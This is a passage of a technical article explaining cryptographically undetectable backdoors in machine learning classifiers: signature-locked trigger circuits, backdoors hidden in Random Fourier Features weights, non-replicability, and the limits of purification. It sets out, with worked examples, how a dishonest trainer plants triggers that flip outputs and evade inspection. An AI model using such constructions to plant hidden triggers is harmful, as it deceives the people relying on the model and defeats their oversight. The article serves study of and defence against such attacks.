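# Undetectable backdoors in machine learning models and the limits of removing them without detection

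## Backdoors, undetectability and purification

A backdoor in a machine learning model is a hidden mechanism that lets whoever holds a secret key change the model's output on inputs of their choice. On other inputs the model behaves as it should. This is a risk whenever one party trains a model and another relies on it, which is common because most users lack the data, hardware and expertise for training. For years researchers built backdoors and detectors in turn, and each new method worked only until somebody beat it. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, settled part of this contest by proving that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a trainer can plant backdoors that no efficient (polynomial-time) test will find. A user who accepts this result can still ask whether some routine treatment would disable an undetected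 backdoor.

### The bank and its loan classifier

The 2022 paper gives the example of a bank that pays a company called Snoogle to train a loan classifier. The classifier decides whether to approve a loan based on the customer's name, age, income, address and requested amount. Before using it, the bank tests it on examples held out of the training data, and it passes. But Snoogle has built in a backdoor that lets any application be approved if it is altered very slightly, for instance in the least significant bits of the requested amount. Snoogle then sells customers a "profile-cleaning" service that tells them which bits to change.

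The bank's test misses the backdoor because it measures an average. Estimating an error rate to within $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ random examples, so ten thousand examples give it to within about one percentage point. That number does not depend on how many different applications are possible, which makes the test practical but also means that it can miss rare inputs. If a share $p$ of ordinary applications would set off the backdoor, then $N$ random test cases include one of them with probability at most $Np$. If setting it off by accident amounts to guessing a 128-bit secret, then $p = 2^{-128}$, and a million test cases include such an application with a probability of at most about $3 \times 10^{-33}$. Snoogle's customers, however, submit applications made to set off the backdoor, which the random test cases almost certainly did not include.

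A more careful bank would also make small changes to each application and check whether the decision suddenly reverses. Whether that helps depends on how well Snoogle has hidden the mechanism, so we need to define what it means for a mechanism to be well hidden.

### Backdoor and Activate

Call the procedure that the client asked for, run without tampering, honest training, or Train. It draws labelled examples from some distribution $\mathcal{D}$ and returns a classifier $h$ whose output is $-1$ or $1$. In the definition that Goldwasser and colleagues gave in 2022, a backdoor consists of two efficient algorithms:

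- Backdoor takes the place of Train. It draws examples from the same distribution and returns a classifier $\tilde h$ together with a secret, the backdoor key $\mathsf{bk}$.
- Activate takes an input $x$ and the key, and returns an activated input $x'$ such that $\|x - x'\| \le \gamma$ and $\tilde h(x') = -\tilde h(x)$.

Activate changes an input by at most $\gamma$, and this change is the trigger that flips the output. The distance can be the number of entries that change or the Euclidean length of the change, and the choice must be specified for each construction. Activate flips the backdoored model's own output on $x$, whether or not that output is correct, so someone with the key can get a bad loan approved or a good one refused. For models that return a number between $-1$ and $1$, the attacker chooses a target of either $-1$ or $1$, and Activate must bring the output within a set tolerance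 of it.

Defenders sometimes need a broader definition of a backdoor. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) counts any malicious choice among the many functions that are accurate on average as a backdoor. In its example, a tax authority buys a fraud detector. The seller might sell evaders a secret respelling of their address ("133 E 64th St." for "133 East 64th Street"), which fits the definition with Activate. The seller might instead write into the model a list of favoured people whose filings always pass. This second attack has no trigger, but a defence proven to work against the broader class also stops it.

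*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) compares the key to a password and shows what goes wrong if the comparison is taken literally. Suppose the model checks whether the least significant bits of the input spell out a fixed password, and if so returns the answer specified by the neighbouring bits. This satisfies the definition, but anyone who reads the model's code can see the check and the password, and can then activate any input. A serious attacker wants to prevent others from discovering the backdoor and also from copying it, which are separate properties.

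### Activated inputs and adversarial examples

An activated input resembles an adversarial example, an input altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. But ordinary adversarial examples don't require a dishonest trainer. Anyone with access to a model can search for one near a given input, and in high dimensions there is a geometric reason to expect that one exists.

Choi and Wu (2026), in *Lecture 16*, notes from an MIT course on cryptography and machine learning, use an inequality due to Talagrand to show that most inputs lie close to an error. If inputs are strings of $d$ random bits and a classifier errs on a share $\mu$ of them, then all but a fraction $e^{-b^2/d}/\mu$ of inputs lie within $b$ bit-flips of an error. With 10,000 bits and an error rate of 1%, flipping at most 300 bits is enough to reach an error from almost 99% of inputs. The number of flips needed grows like $\sqrt{d}$.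 The argument doesn't cover every input, and it assumes that the bits are independent, which is rarely true of real data.

According to the 2022 paper, planted backdoors differ from natural adversarial examples in several ways. Only the trainer and the trainer's friends have the key needed to activate one. The trigger can be far smaller, about $d^{\varepsilon}$ for some small $\varepsilon$ rather than $\sqrt{d}$. Even if honest training were guaranteed to produce models without adversarial examples, a dishonest trainer could return a model in which every input has one. A proof that the trainer ran the right program on the right data does not rule out a backdoor, because the trainer may have chosen the program's random numbers dishonestly.

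The definition of a backdoor does not require the key to give its holder more power than a clever search would give anyone. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out that for one of the 2022 constructions, which hides the key in a model's random weights, an efficient attacker without the key can outdo the key-holder. They therefore measure a backdoor's strength as the ratio of what the key-holder can achieve to what any efficient outsider can, and regard a backdoor as meaningful only if this ratio exceeds one.

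### What an inspector may see

The definition of undetectability rests on computational indistinguishability, a notion from cryptography. Two random sources are computationally indistinguishable if every efficient test outputs "yes" on both with almost the same probability. More exactly, the gap between the two probabilities must shrink faster than one over any polynomial in $n$, a security parameter that the designer raises to make attacks harder. Suppose one source produces the results of 1,000 fair coin tosses, while the other uses a cryptographic generator to stretch the results of 128 tosses into 1,000 bits. The second source can produce at most $2^{128}$ of the $2^{1000}$ possible strings, so a tester with unlimited time could run the generator on every possible starting string and look for a match. But if the generator is secure, no efficient tester does noticeably better than guessing.

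Undetectability carries this over to models. Training involves random choices, so Train gives a probability distribution over models, and Backdoor gives another. The backdoor is undetectable with respect to Train if the two distributions are indistinguishable, whatever the data. The versions of the definition differ in how much the inspector gets to work with:

| Property | What the inspector may use | Time allowed | How close the two cases must be |
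|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box undetectable | Inputs of the inspector's choice and the model's outputs on them | Polynomial | Gap below one over any polynomial |
| White-box undetectable | The complete model, including architecture and all weights | Polynomial | Gap below one over any polynomial |
| Statistically undetectable | The complete model | Unlimited | Total variation distance tends to zero |

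Unlike in much of the experimental literature, "black-box" and "white-box" here describe the inspector's access, not the attacker's. A white-box undetectable backdoor is also black-box undetectable, because an inspector who has the weights can run the model on any input. The 2022 paper also defines a weaker form of undetectability for inspectors who see only summary statistics such as the average loss, which is roughly the position of the bank with its held-out examples.

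Total variation distance, in the last row, is the largest gap in probability that any test can achieve between two distributions. At a distance of 0.01, an inspector who receives one model, equally likely to be honest or backdoored, will guess right at most 50.5% of the time. Better algorithms or hardware cannot raise that limit, whereas the computational guarantees would fail if someone broke the underlying cryptography. But the definition that Bogdanov and colleagues use lets the distance go to zero slowly. For their own construction, they describe an efficient test whose small advantage shrinks too slowly to meet the computational standard. A backdoor can therefore be statistically undetectable by their definition without being white-box undetectable.

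All of these properties are relative to honest training, so they depend on the choice of Train. A trainer can use digital signatures to add a black-box undetectable backdoor to the output of any training procedure. Kalavasis and colleagues think a white-box undetectable backdoor is unlikely to be possible for every procedure, and the known results each assume a particular kind of honest training. Theirs assumes that every honest trainer scrambles the finished network with a cryptographic technique called obfuscation before releasing it. A scrambled network is not suspicious under that assumption, but it would seem very odd to a client who had ordered an ordinary network.

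Undetectable backdoors also limit how well the bank can verify a model's robustness. Suppose a training procedure produces perfectly robust models, meaning that no small change to an input ever flips the answer. If the procedure admits an undetectable backdoor, then there are models in which every input has a nearby input with the opposite answer, and no efficient inspector can tell them from the robust ones. The bank therefore cannot rule out such reversals by checking the finished model. Goldwasser and colleagues regard this as a significant obstacle to certifying robustness in general, and the reasoning also applies to robust training methods not yet invented.

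### Copying a backdoor, and training it away

Snoogle also risks competition from its customers, who each see one application before and after cleaning. If the trigger is always the same alteration, a customer could find it by comparing the two versions and set up a rival business. A backdoor is non-replicable if seeing activated inputs does not help someone who lacks the key make new ones.

The formal definition of non-replicability compares two attackers, both of which receive the backdoored model and try to produce a pair of nearby inputs on which it gives different outputs. The first may also submit polynomially many inputs of its choice and receive an activated version of each, while the second has only the model. The backdoor is non-replicable if for every efficient attacker of the first kind there is an efficient attacker of the second kind that succeeds almost as often. The first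 attacker's pair may not include an activated input that it was given. Otherwise it could win trivially by pairing that input with a new neighbour on which the model still gives the ordinary answer.

The definition uses a comparison because the model may have natural adversarial examples, in which case no backdoor could meet an absolute requirement that nobody without the key can find such a pair. Choi and Wu state the absolute version in their notes, and it is a fair reading when honest training yields robust models. Non-replicability is independent of undetectability. The 2022 signature-based backdoor is non-replicable but only black-box undetectable in general, while the one in random weights is white-box undetectable but very easy to copy, since activation adds the same vector to every input.

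A third property, persistence, concerns whether a backdoor survives further training. Clients often continue training a model after receiving it, usually by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that reduces some measure of error, the loss $\ell$. One step replaces the weights $w$ by $w - \eta \nabla \ell(w)$, where $\eta$ is a small step size. The 2022 paper calls a network persistent with respect to $\ell$ if $\nabla \ell(w) = 0$. Any number of steps then leaves the weights unchanged, so any backdoor in the network remains. The condition does not cover a client who adds random noise to the weights, deletes some of them, or discards them and keeps only the model's answers.

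### Removing what nobody can find

Purification means processing a model, or the way one uses it, so that any backdoor stops working while ordinary accuracy survives. Blind purification does so without knowing whether there is a backdoor or what it looks like. A defender has broadly these options:

- Change the weights, by training further on trusted data, pruning away parts of the network or adding noise.
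- Rebuild the model from its answers. The defender queries the suspect model on inputs of the defender's own choosing and constructs a new model from the results, so a backdoor can reach the new model only through those answers.
- Wrap the model at prediction time. The weights stay as they are, but for each input the defender queries the model on several other inputs, either close to the original or spread over the whole input space, and combines the answers.

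Alam and Saalmann (2026), in *Lecture 17*, from the same MIT course, describe such treatments as offline or online post-processing. In the 2024 paper, Goldwasser and colleagues make a related distinction between global methods, which produce a whole clean model, and local ones, which produce only the clean answer for the input at hand and can require far fewer resources. A defender with enough trusted data can always discard the suspect model and train a new one, so purification is worthwhile only if it takes considerably fewer resources than retraining. It must also do little harm to honest models, since a blind defender will treat those too.

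A client who has specified the training procedure exactly could prevent a backdoor by demanding a cryptographic proof that the trainer followed it, provided the proof also covers the random numbers used. Producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training itself. This approach also does not help a client like the bank, which hired Snoogle for its expertise and has no procedure of its own to specify.

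A backdoor that cannot be detected may still be removable. In Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors*, Or Zamir, who co-wrote the 2022 paper, compared removal to using hand sanitizer, because people can clean their hands without knowing they are dirty. Undetectability limits what an inspector can learn about a model, but it does not directly guarantee that a backdoor will survive changes to the model, and the mechanism may well be fragile.

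A purifier that works does not necessarily provide a way to detect backdoors. Comparing a model's answers before and after purification does not expose a well-hidden backdoor, because the changes that would reveal it are on activated inputs, which the inspector cannot find without the key. Comparing the weights does not help either, because purification also alters models without backdoors.

The same reasoning implies that a defender without the key cannot efficiently test whether purification has removed a white-box undetectable backdoor. If an honest and a backdoored model are white-box indistinguishable, they remain so after any efficient treatment of both, even if the backdoor survives. Confidence in a purifier therefore has to come from a proof about the procedure or from trials by people who planted the backdoor themselves. Secure mitigation is purification with a proof that the result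 is essentially the same whatever accurate model went in. Trials usually measure the attack success rate, the share of activated inputs on which the model gives the attacker's chosen output.

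## Backdoors locked by a digital signature

The simplest backdoor with a proof of undetectability leaves the client's classifier as it is and adds a second circuit beside it. The circuit checks each input for a secret pattern. If the pattern is present, a switch at the end replaces the classifier's answer with one that the attacker has written into the input. Otherwise, the classifier's answer goes through unchanged. Goldwasser and colleagues build this in two steps, first with a simple checksum as the pattern and then with a digital signature. The construction requires no training data and no assumptions about the classifier's design, so anyone who handles a finished model before the client gets it could add the backdoor.

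### The checksum version

Suppose inputs have $d$ real coordinates. The attacker picks a number $n$ much smaller than $d$ (2048, say), divides the coordinates into $n$ groups $I_1, \dots, I_n$ of nearly equal size, and draws a secret string $v$ of $n$ random bits. Let $\operatorname{sgn}(x_j)$ be 1 if $x_j$ is zero or positive, and 0 if it is negative. A group's parity is 1 if an odd number of its coordinates have $\operatorname{sgn}(x_j) = 1$, and 0 otherwise. The checksum passes if every group has the parity that $v$ prescribes:

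$$c(x) = \bigwedge_{i=1}^{n} \Big( \bigoplus_{j \in I_i} \operatorname{sgn}(x_j) = v_i \Big).$$

The attacker also picks one coordinate, $x_{\text{out}}$, to encode the desired answer. When $c(x) = 1$, the backdoored classifier $\tilde h$ returns $1$ if $x_{\text{out}}$ is zero or positive and $-1$ if it is negative. When $c(x) \neq 1$, it returns $h(x)$, the original classifier's answer.

Take a toy case with six coordinates and $n = 2$. The groups are the first three and the last three coordinates, the secret is $v = (1, 1)$, and the last coordinate is $x_{\text{out}}$. The original classifier refuses this application, and the attacker wants it approved:

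| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Parities | Checksum | Output of $\tilde h$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original input | 0.4, −1.2, 0.7 | −0.3, 0.9, −0.5 | 0, 1 | Fails | $h(x) = -1$ |
| Activated input | −0.4, −1.2, 0.7 | 0.3, 0.9, 0.5 | 1, 1 | Passes | $1$ |

The attacker first makes $x_{\text{out}}$ positive by changing −0.5 to 0.5. Group 2 now has two positive coordinates, so its parity drops from 1 to 0, and the attacker restores it by changing −0.3 to 0.3. Group 1 has parity 0 and should have parity 1, so the attacker changes 0.4 to −0.4, for a total of three changes. In general, one change sets $x_{\text{out}}$ and at most one more per group repairs the parities, so $n + 1$ changes are always enough. Each change flips only the sign of a coordinate. The attacker can repair a group's parity using any of its coordinates except $x_{\text{out}}$, and can therefore choose one close to zero, where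 flipping the sign changes the input very little.

An ordinary input can also pass the checksum by accident. With $n = 2$, there are four equally likely secrets, and exactly one matches the input's parities, so the chance is 1 in 4. With $n$ groups, each parity matches its secret bit with probability one half, and all of them match with probability $2^{-n}$. This probability is over the attacker's choice of $v$ and is the same for every input.

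The checksum alone resists a tester who can only query the model, and choosing the test inputs carefully helps little. Until a query passes the checksum, every answer comes from $h$, so the tester learns only that the inputs tried so far were not activated. After $q$ queries, the probability of having hit an activated input is at most $q \cdot 2^{-n}$, no matter how much computing power the tester has.

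It fails against anyone who opens the model, because the secret $v$ is part of the circuit. It also fails against customers. A customer who knows the groups can compute $v$ from a single activated input by taking the parity of its sign bits in each group. One who doesn't know the groups can collect about $d$ sufficiently varied activated inputs, whose sign bits all satisfy the same $n$ linear equations, and use Gaussian elimination to recover both the groups and the secret.

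A neural network can implement the whole mechanism. A perceptron, the simplest artificial neuron, outputs 1 if a weighted sum of its inputs reaches a threshold, and 0 otherwise. With two inputs of weight 1, a threshold of 2 gives AND and a threshold of 1 gives OR. A single input of weight −1 with threshold 0 gives NOT. A perceptron network can therefore implement any Boolean circuit whose gates each take a bounded number of inputs, with the same depth as the circuit. Additional perceptrons copy the sign of $x_{\text{out}}$ from layer to layer until it reaches the switch.

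### Signing and verifying

With a checksum, whoever can check the pattern can also produce it. Digital signatures separate the two abilities. A signature scheme consists of three efficient algorithms:

- Gen produces a pair of keys, a secret signing key $\mathsf{sk}$ and a public verification key $\mathsf{vk}$.
- Sign takes $\mathsf{sk}$ and a message $m$ and returns a signature $\sigma$.
- Verify takes $\mathsf{vk}$, $m$ and $\sigma$, and accepts or rejects.

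The construction requires a strongly unforgeable signature scheme. A forger gets the verification key and may ask for signatures on polynomially many messages of its choice. The scheme is strongly unforgeable if every efficient forger has only a negligible chance of producing a valid pair $(m, \sigma)$ that it has not already received. "Strongly" means that a new signature on an old message also counts as a forgery. ECDSA, a widely used scheme based on elliptic curves, doesn't meet this standard without modification. Its signatures are pairs of numbers, and anyone can turn a valid signature into a second one for the same message by negating one of the numbers. A customer could thus make a new activated input from an old one, so an attacker using ECDSA would have to make Verify reject one of the two versions.

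According to Quanta Magazine, Shafi Goldwasser and two colleagues developed the first signature scheme with a rigorous security proof in 1988. Later work showed how to build strongly unforgeable signatures from any one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to invert. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but almost all of cryptography needs them, so Bogdanov and colleagues call their existence the minimal cryptographic assumption. If they do not exist, neither these signatures nor secure encryption is possible.

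### The backdoored function

For the signature version, let an input be a string of $d$ bits, and let signatures be $n$ bits long, with $d > n + 1$. Split the input into three parts, $x = (w, y, \sigma)$, where $\sigma$ is the last $n$ bits, $y$ is the single bit before them, and $w$ is everything else. Backdoor runs Gen, keeps $\mathsf{sk}$ as the backdoor key, and returns the model

$$\tilde h(w, y, \sigma) = \begin{cases} (-1)^y & \text{if } \mathrm{Verify}(\mathsf{vk}, (w, y), \sigma) \text{ accepts,} \\ h(w, y, \sigma) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

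To activate an input, the attacker sets $y$ to 0 to get an output of $1$, or to 1 to get an output of $-1$. The attacker then computes $\sigma = \mathrm{Sign}(\mathsf{sk}, (w, y))$ and writes $y$ and $\sigma$ over the last $n + 1$ bits. The model returns the chosen value. At most $n + 1$ bits change, so the Euclidean distance between the original and activated inputs is at most $\sqrt{n+1}$. The part $w$, which should contain everything that matters about the input, does not change.

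The signature covers $w$ and $y$, so each application needs its own signature. If a customer pastes the signature from one application into another, Verify rejects it. Verify also rejects a signature if a single bit of the signed message changes, which makes the basic version fragile under input noise. An error-correcting code can reduce this fragility. Goldwasser and colleagues note that the construction also works for real-valued inputs, for instance by letting the sign of each coordinate stand for one bit.

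In 2020, Garg, Jha, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody had already used the same property of signatures to defend classifiers against adversarial examples. Their classifiers check a signature on each input. Adversarial examples may still exist, but no efficient attacker can find them.

### How large the trigger is

An image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel has 150,528 values. Storing a 512-bit signature and one output bit, at one bit per value, takes up 513 of them, or about 0.34%. On average only half of those change, since the others already hold the right bit. If the attacker uses the least significant bit of each 8-bit value, each change is one step out of 255, which nobody would see.

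The trigger is small for an image, but it is still larger than the roughly $\sqrt{d}$ changes (about 388 here) that natural adversarial examples need. The signature stays the same length as inputs grow, so, ignoring constant factors, the trigger needs fewer changes than a natural adversarial example only when the input has more than about 263,000 values. Short inputs are a bigger problem. The age, income and amount fields on the bank's loan form have far fewer than 513 bits to spare, so Snoogle would have to hide most of the signature in the free text of the name and address.

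The signature's length also depends on which scheme the attacker trusts. ECDSA on the P-256 curve gives 512-bit signatures, but Chrome plans to stop trusting certificate authorities' P-256 keys on 15 March 2027, according to Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026). Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, but said the findings do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards institute. The shortest signatures in ML-DSA, one of those standards, are 2,420 bytes long. Embedding one at one bit per value would use almost 13% of the values in the same image.

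Breaking the signature scheme would mainly help people who have the verification key, such as an inspector who has read it out of the model. They could forge signatures and so activate the backdoor on any input. The theorem doesn't depend on any particular scheme, so an attacker who loses confidence in one can use another in the next model.

### Why queries don't reveal it

Suppose an efficient tester queries either $h$ or $\tilde h$, and its probability of answering "backdoored" differs by $\varepsilon$ between the two. The models give the same answer on every input without a valid signature, so the tester behaves the same way with both until it submits a valid signature. Therefore $\varepsilon$ cannot exceed the probability that the tester ever submits one.

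We can therefore use the tester to build a forger, which receives $\mathsf{vk}$ but not $\mathsf{sk}$. The forger trains $h$ itself, answers the tester's queries with $h$, and runs Verify on each query. When Verify accepts, the forger has a valid signature produced without $\mathsf{sk}$. It succeeds with probability at least $\varepsilon$ and runs in polynomial time, so if the scheme is secure, $\varepsilon$ must be negligible. The backdoor is thus black-box undetectable for every training procedure, since the argument puts no conditions on $h$.

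Much of the argument still holds when the tester can read the weights. Suppose a searcher has complete descriptions of $\tilde h$ and $h$ and looks for an input on which they differ. Any such input contains a valid signature. A forger could write out the description of $\tilde h$ for the searcher, because it contains the verification key but not the signing key. Finding a difference is therefore as hard as forging a signature, whether the searcher uses gradients, random trials or an efficient method not yet invented. An inspector could recognise the verification circuit and be certain that the model has a backdoor, but still be unable to produce an input that activates it.

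The same fact implies that $\tilde h$ is essentially as accurate as $h$. If the two models disagreed on a noticeable share of ordinary inputs, sampling from the data distribution would be an efficient way to find a disagreement and thus forge a signature. The disagreement must therefore be negligible. The model $\tilde h$ also shares $h$'s natural errors and adversarial examples. A search for robustness problems may well find some of these, but they are not evidence of tampering.

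### Why activated inputs don't help a copier

A customer who wants to compete with Snoogle has the model and a collection of activated applications. Non-replicability requires that some attacker with only the model could do almost as well. The proof constructs that attacker by showing how an outsider can produce an equally useful collection without help.

The outsider generates a fresh key pair $(\mathsf{vk}', \mathsf{sk}')$, replaces $\mathsf{vk}$ in the model with $\mathsf{vk}'$, and runs the customer's copying method on the altered model. Whenever the method calls for an activated input, the outsider makes one with $\mathsf{sk}'$. The copying method cannot distinguish the altered model from the original, because both key pairs come from Gen and have the same distribution.

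The method outputs a pair of nearby inputs on which the altered model gives different answers. By the rules, neither is an activated input it has already received. If either contained a valid signature under $\mathsf{vk}'$, the message and signature would form a new valid pair, which is a forgery. This step requires strong unforgeability, which also rules out a new signature on an already signed message. Except with negligible probability, then, neither input activates the altered backdoor, and both answers come from $h$. Swapping the keys didn't affect $h$, so the pair also works against the original model unless one of the inputs contains a valid signature under the original key, which would again be a forgery. The outsider thus succeeds almost as often as the customer, without having seen any genuine activated inputs.

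Any pair that the customer finds is therefore almost certainly a natural adversarial example. The customer can still submit an application that Snoogle has already activated, repeatedly if the bank allows it.

### What an inspector sees in the weights

This construction does not hide the verification circuit. Michael Kim, a co-author of the 2022 paper, told Quanta Magazine that the verifier might be just Python code with an "if" statement in it. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) describes a similar layout for images, with the verification circuit in a separate block beside the classifier. Honest training does not produce such a block, so an inspector who finds one can tell that the model is backdoored, and white-box undetectability fails. The inspector can then remove the backdoor completely by disconnecting the block. A client who doesn't look inside the model can't do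 this, and further gradient descent would usually leave the block in place.

Goldwasser and colleagues take some steps towards making the circuit less conspicuous. A verification algorithm may take many steps in sequence, and a network much deeper than the client expected would look suspicious. To keep the network shallow, they lengthen the signature to include a complete transcript of the verification. The network then only has to check that each step follows from the previous ones. Each check involves a fixed number of bits, all the checks can run in parallel, and a single AND combines the results. The backdoored network has depth $\max(c, d)$, where $d$ now stands for the original network's depth and $c$ is a constant. However, the trigger has to be larger, since the transcript must fit into the input as well.

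They also give a more specific version, based on a signature scheme by Cash, Hofheinz, Kiltz and Peikert that uses lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. In this scheme the message $\mathbf m$ and the signature $\boldsymbol\sigma$ are strings of zeros and ones, and a signature is valid if

$$\mathbf m \cdot \mathbf A_i \cdot \boldsymbol\sigma = y_i \pmod q$$

for every $i$. The matrices $\mathbf A_i$ and the numbers $y_i$ belong to the verification key. Without the signing key, finding a zero-one solution is hard, and so is finding one that satisfies the equations only approximately. The verification takes four layers:

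1. Perceptrons multiply every bit of the message by every bit of the signature.
2. Each unit adds up these products with weights taken from $\mathbf A_i$, subtracts $y_i$ to get a number $z$, and computes $\sin(\pi z / q)$.
3. Threshold units output 1 where the sine is close to zero, and 0 elsewhere.
4. One perceptron takes the AND of the results.

The sine does the modular arithmetic, because it is near zero only when $z$ is close to a multiple of $q$. With $q = 8$, for example, it is 0 at $z = 16$, about 0.38 at $z = 17$ and 1 at $z = 20$. The second layer thus computes weighted sums followed by a fixed nonlinear function, as ordinary networks do, and the complete network has depth $\max(d, 4)$.

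The security of this version depends on lattice problems being hard to solve. The post-quantum standards depend on the same assumption. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports on four papers that Anthropic released about such systems. One describes new ways for a quantum computer to attack two of the standards, though these attacks pose no immediate threat. Results in the other three support the security of lattice-based encryption.

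Hard lattice problems keep outsiders from forging a signature, but they don't make the weights look like those of an ordinary trained network. Goldwasser and colleagues think that their four-layer network looks more like a trained one than an arbitrary verification circuit would, but they could not prove it. As described, each unit in the first layer multiplies exactly two bits, and the second layer has whole-number weights copied from a key. An inspector could look for either feature. Bogdanov and colleagues see a general obstacle in that nearly all cryptographic systems depend on exact arithmetic in rigid algebraic structures, which is hard to express in models that learn from noisy data. Kalavasis and colleagues keep the signatures for non-replicability and use obfuscation to hide the circuit.

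## Backdoors hidden in a model's random weights

Inspecting a model with a signature backdoor reveals a verification circuit that honest training would not have produced. Goldwasser and colleagues also give a construction that adds nothing to the model, for a training method that leaves part of the network at its random starting values. The attacker follows this method faithfully on the client's data, except that they draw the random values from a distribution with a hidden pattern. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, the backdoor is white-box undetectable even if the client sees the finished weights, the training data and all the random values.

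### Random Fourier Features

Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht introduced the training method, Random Fourier Features, in 2007. It produces a neural network with one hidden layer of $m$ units. Each unit has a weight vector $g_i$, whose $d$ entries are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, and a phase $b_i$, a random number between 0 and 1. From an input $x$ the unit computes a feature

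$$\phi_i(x) = \cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i)\big),$$

where the inner product $\langle g_i, x\rangle$ is the sum of the products of matching entries. The output layer adds up the features with weights $w_i$ and takes the sign:

$$h(x) = \operatorname{sgn}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i\, \phi_i(x)\Big).$$

Training adjusts only the output weights $w_i$ and leaves the vectors $g_i$ and the phases fixed, so it is an ordinary linear classification problem and takes little computation. Nearby inputs tend to have similar features, and with enough units the network does about as well as a Gaussian kernel method, a classifier that compares each new input with the training examples and takes more computation. For a fixed accuracy, the number of units needed grows roughly like $d \log d$.

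The attacker changes only how the vectors $g_i$ are drawn. The phases, data and linear training method stay as the client specified, and the client may even require a method designed to resist adversarial examples.

### Gaussian pancakes

The attacker picks a secret vector, the backdoor key $\mathsf{bk}$, and then draws each $g_i$ from a distribution that looks normal, except that $\langle g_i, \mathsf{bk}\rangle$ is almost always very close to a half-integer such as $-2.5$, $0.5$ or $3.5$. With honestly sampled weights, this inner product could have any fractional part.

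Geometrically, the backdoored weight vectors lie in thin parallel layers at right angles to the key, which is why researchers call the distribution "Gaussian pancakes". Let $\gamma$ be the length of the key and $t$ the component of a weight vector along it. The density of $t$ is proportional to

$$e^{-t^2/2} \sum_{k} \exp\left(-\frac{(\gamma t - k - \tfrac12)^2}{2\beta^2}\right),$$

where $k$ runs over all whole numbers. The first factor is the usual bell curve. The sum is close to zero unless $\gamma t$ is near a half-integer, so it cuts the bell curve into evenly spaced slices, $1/\gamma$ apart, whose thickness depends on $\beta$. A histogram with bins wider than the gaps would look normal. In every direction at right angles to the key, the weights really are normal.

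The attacker makes the key sparse to keep the trigger small. For a constant $c$, the attacker picks $r = d^{1/c}$ of the $d$ coordinates at random, generates pancakes in only those coordinates, and fills the others with independent normal draws. The key then has $d^{1/c}$ non-zero entries and length $2\sqrt{r} = 2d^{1/2c}$.

### Why adding the key flips the answer

To activate an input, the attacker adds the key to it. Write $\langle g_i, \mathsf{bk}\rangle = k_i + \tfrac12 + e_i$, where $k_i$ is a whole number and $e_i$ is an error no larger than some small $\tau$. Then

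$$\begin{aligned}
\phi_i(x + \mathsf{bk}) &= \cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i) + 2\pi\langle g_i, \mathsf{bk}\rangle\big) \\
&= \cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i + e_i) + 2\pi k_i + \pi\big) \\
&= \cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i + e_i) + \pi\big) \\
&= -\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i + e_i)\big) \\
&\approx -\phi_i(x).
\end{aligned}$$

The first line splits the inner product into two parts, and the next substitutes the near-half-integer. The term $2\pi k_i$ is a whole number of turns, so it drops out. The remaining $\pi$ is half a turn, which reverses the sign of the cosine. Ignoring $e_i$ in the last step changes the feature by at most $2\pi\tau$.

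Here is a toy network with three units:

| Unit | Output weight | $\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i$ | Feature before | $\langle g_i, \mathsf{bk}\rangle$ | Feature after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.809 | 3.498 | −0.816 |
| 2 | −0.64 | 2.30 | −0.309 | −5.501 | 0.303 |
| 3 | 0.48 | −0.95 | 0.951 | 0.502 | −0.947 |

The weighted sum of the features goes from 1.14 to −1.14, so the classification flips. The calculation doesn't depend on $x$, so the same key works for every input. If the weights had no backdoor, adding this vector would change each feature by an unrelated amount, and the sum would come out positive or negative more or less at random.

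The small errors add up over many units. If the output weights have total length 1, the combined error is at most $2\pi\tau\sqrt{m}$, and the answer is certain to flip if the original sum was further from zero than that. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore assume that, for some constant $a$, the sum has absolute value at least $m^{-a}$ for every valid input. The attacker can then make the layers thin enough to keep the error below this margin. If the assumption holds only for some inputs, the backdoor still works on those. For inputs very close to the decision boundary, the attacker can use standard methods of finding adversarial examples.

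### How small the key can be

The image in the signature example has $d = 150{,}528$ values. With $c = 3$, the key has about 53 non-zero entries and a length of about 14.6. Activating the backdoor changes about 53 of the image's values (0.035%), whereas a 512-bit signature and its output bit took up 513.

However, the individual changes are large. A length of $2\sqrt{r}$ spread over $r$ entries means a typical change of 2 per entry, whatever $d$ and $c$ are. If the model takes pixel values between 0 and 1, adding 2 to one of them makes it invalid. Unlike a signature, this key can't be hidden in the least significant bits. Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) note in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* that the construction assumes inputs remain meaningful to the model after the addition.

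A very sparse key also weakens the guarantee. The proof of undetectability relies on a lattice problem with as many dimensions as the key has non-zero entries, and computers solve 53-dimensional lattice problems easily. An inspector would also have to find the right 53 coordinates, but that difficulty isn't part of the proof. The theorem is asymptotic, so for any fixed $c$ the problem becomes hard as $d$ grows, but there is no stated bound on how large $d$ must be. Collins and colleagues, who built the backdoor with ordinary Python libraries, give the same warning about their own test sizes. For the image, an attacker who wants a few hundred dimensions must alter a few hundred values, which is about the $\sqrt{d} \approx 388$ that a natural adversarial example needs, so the backdoor loses most of its advantage in sparsity.

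### From an inspector to a lattice problem

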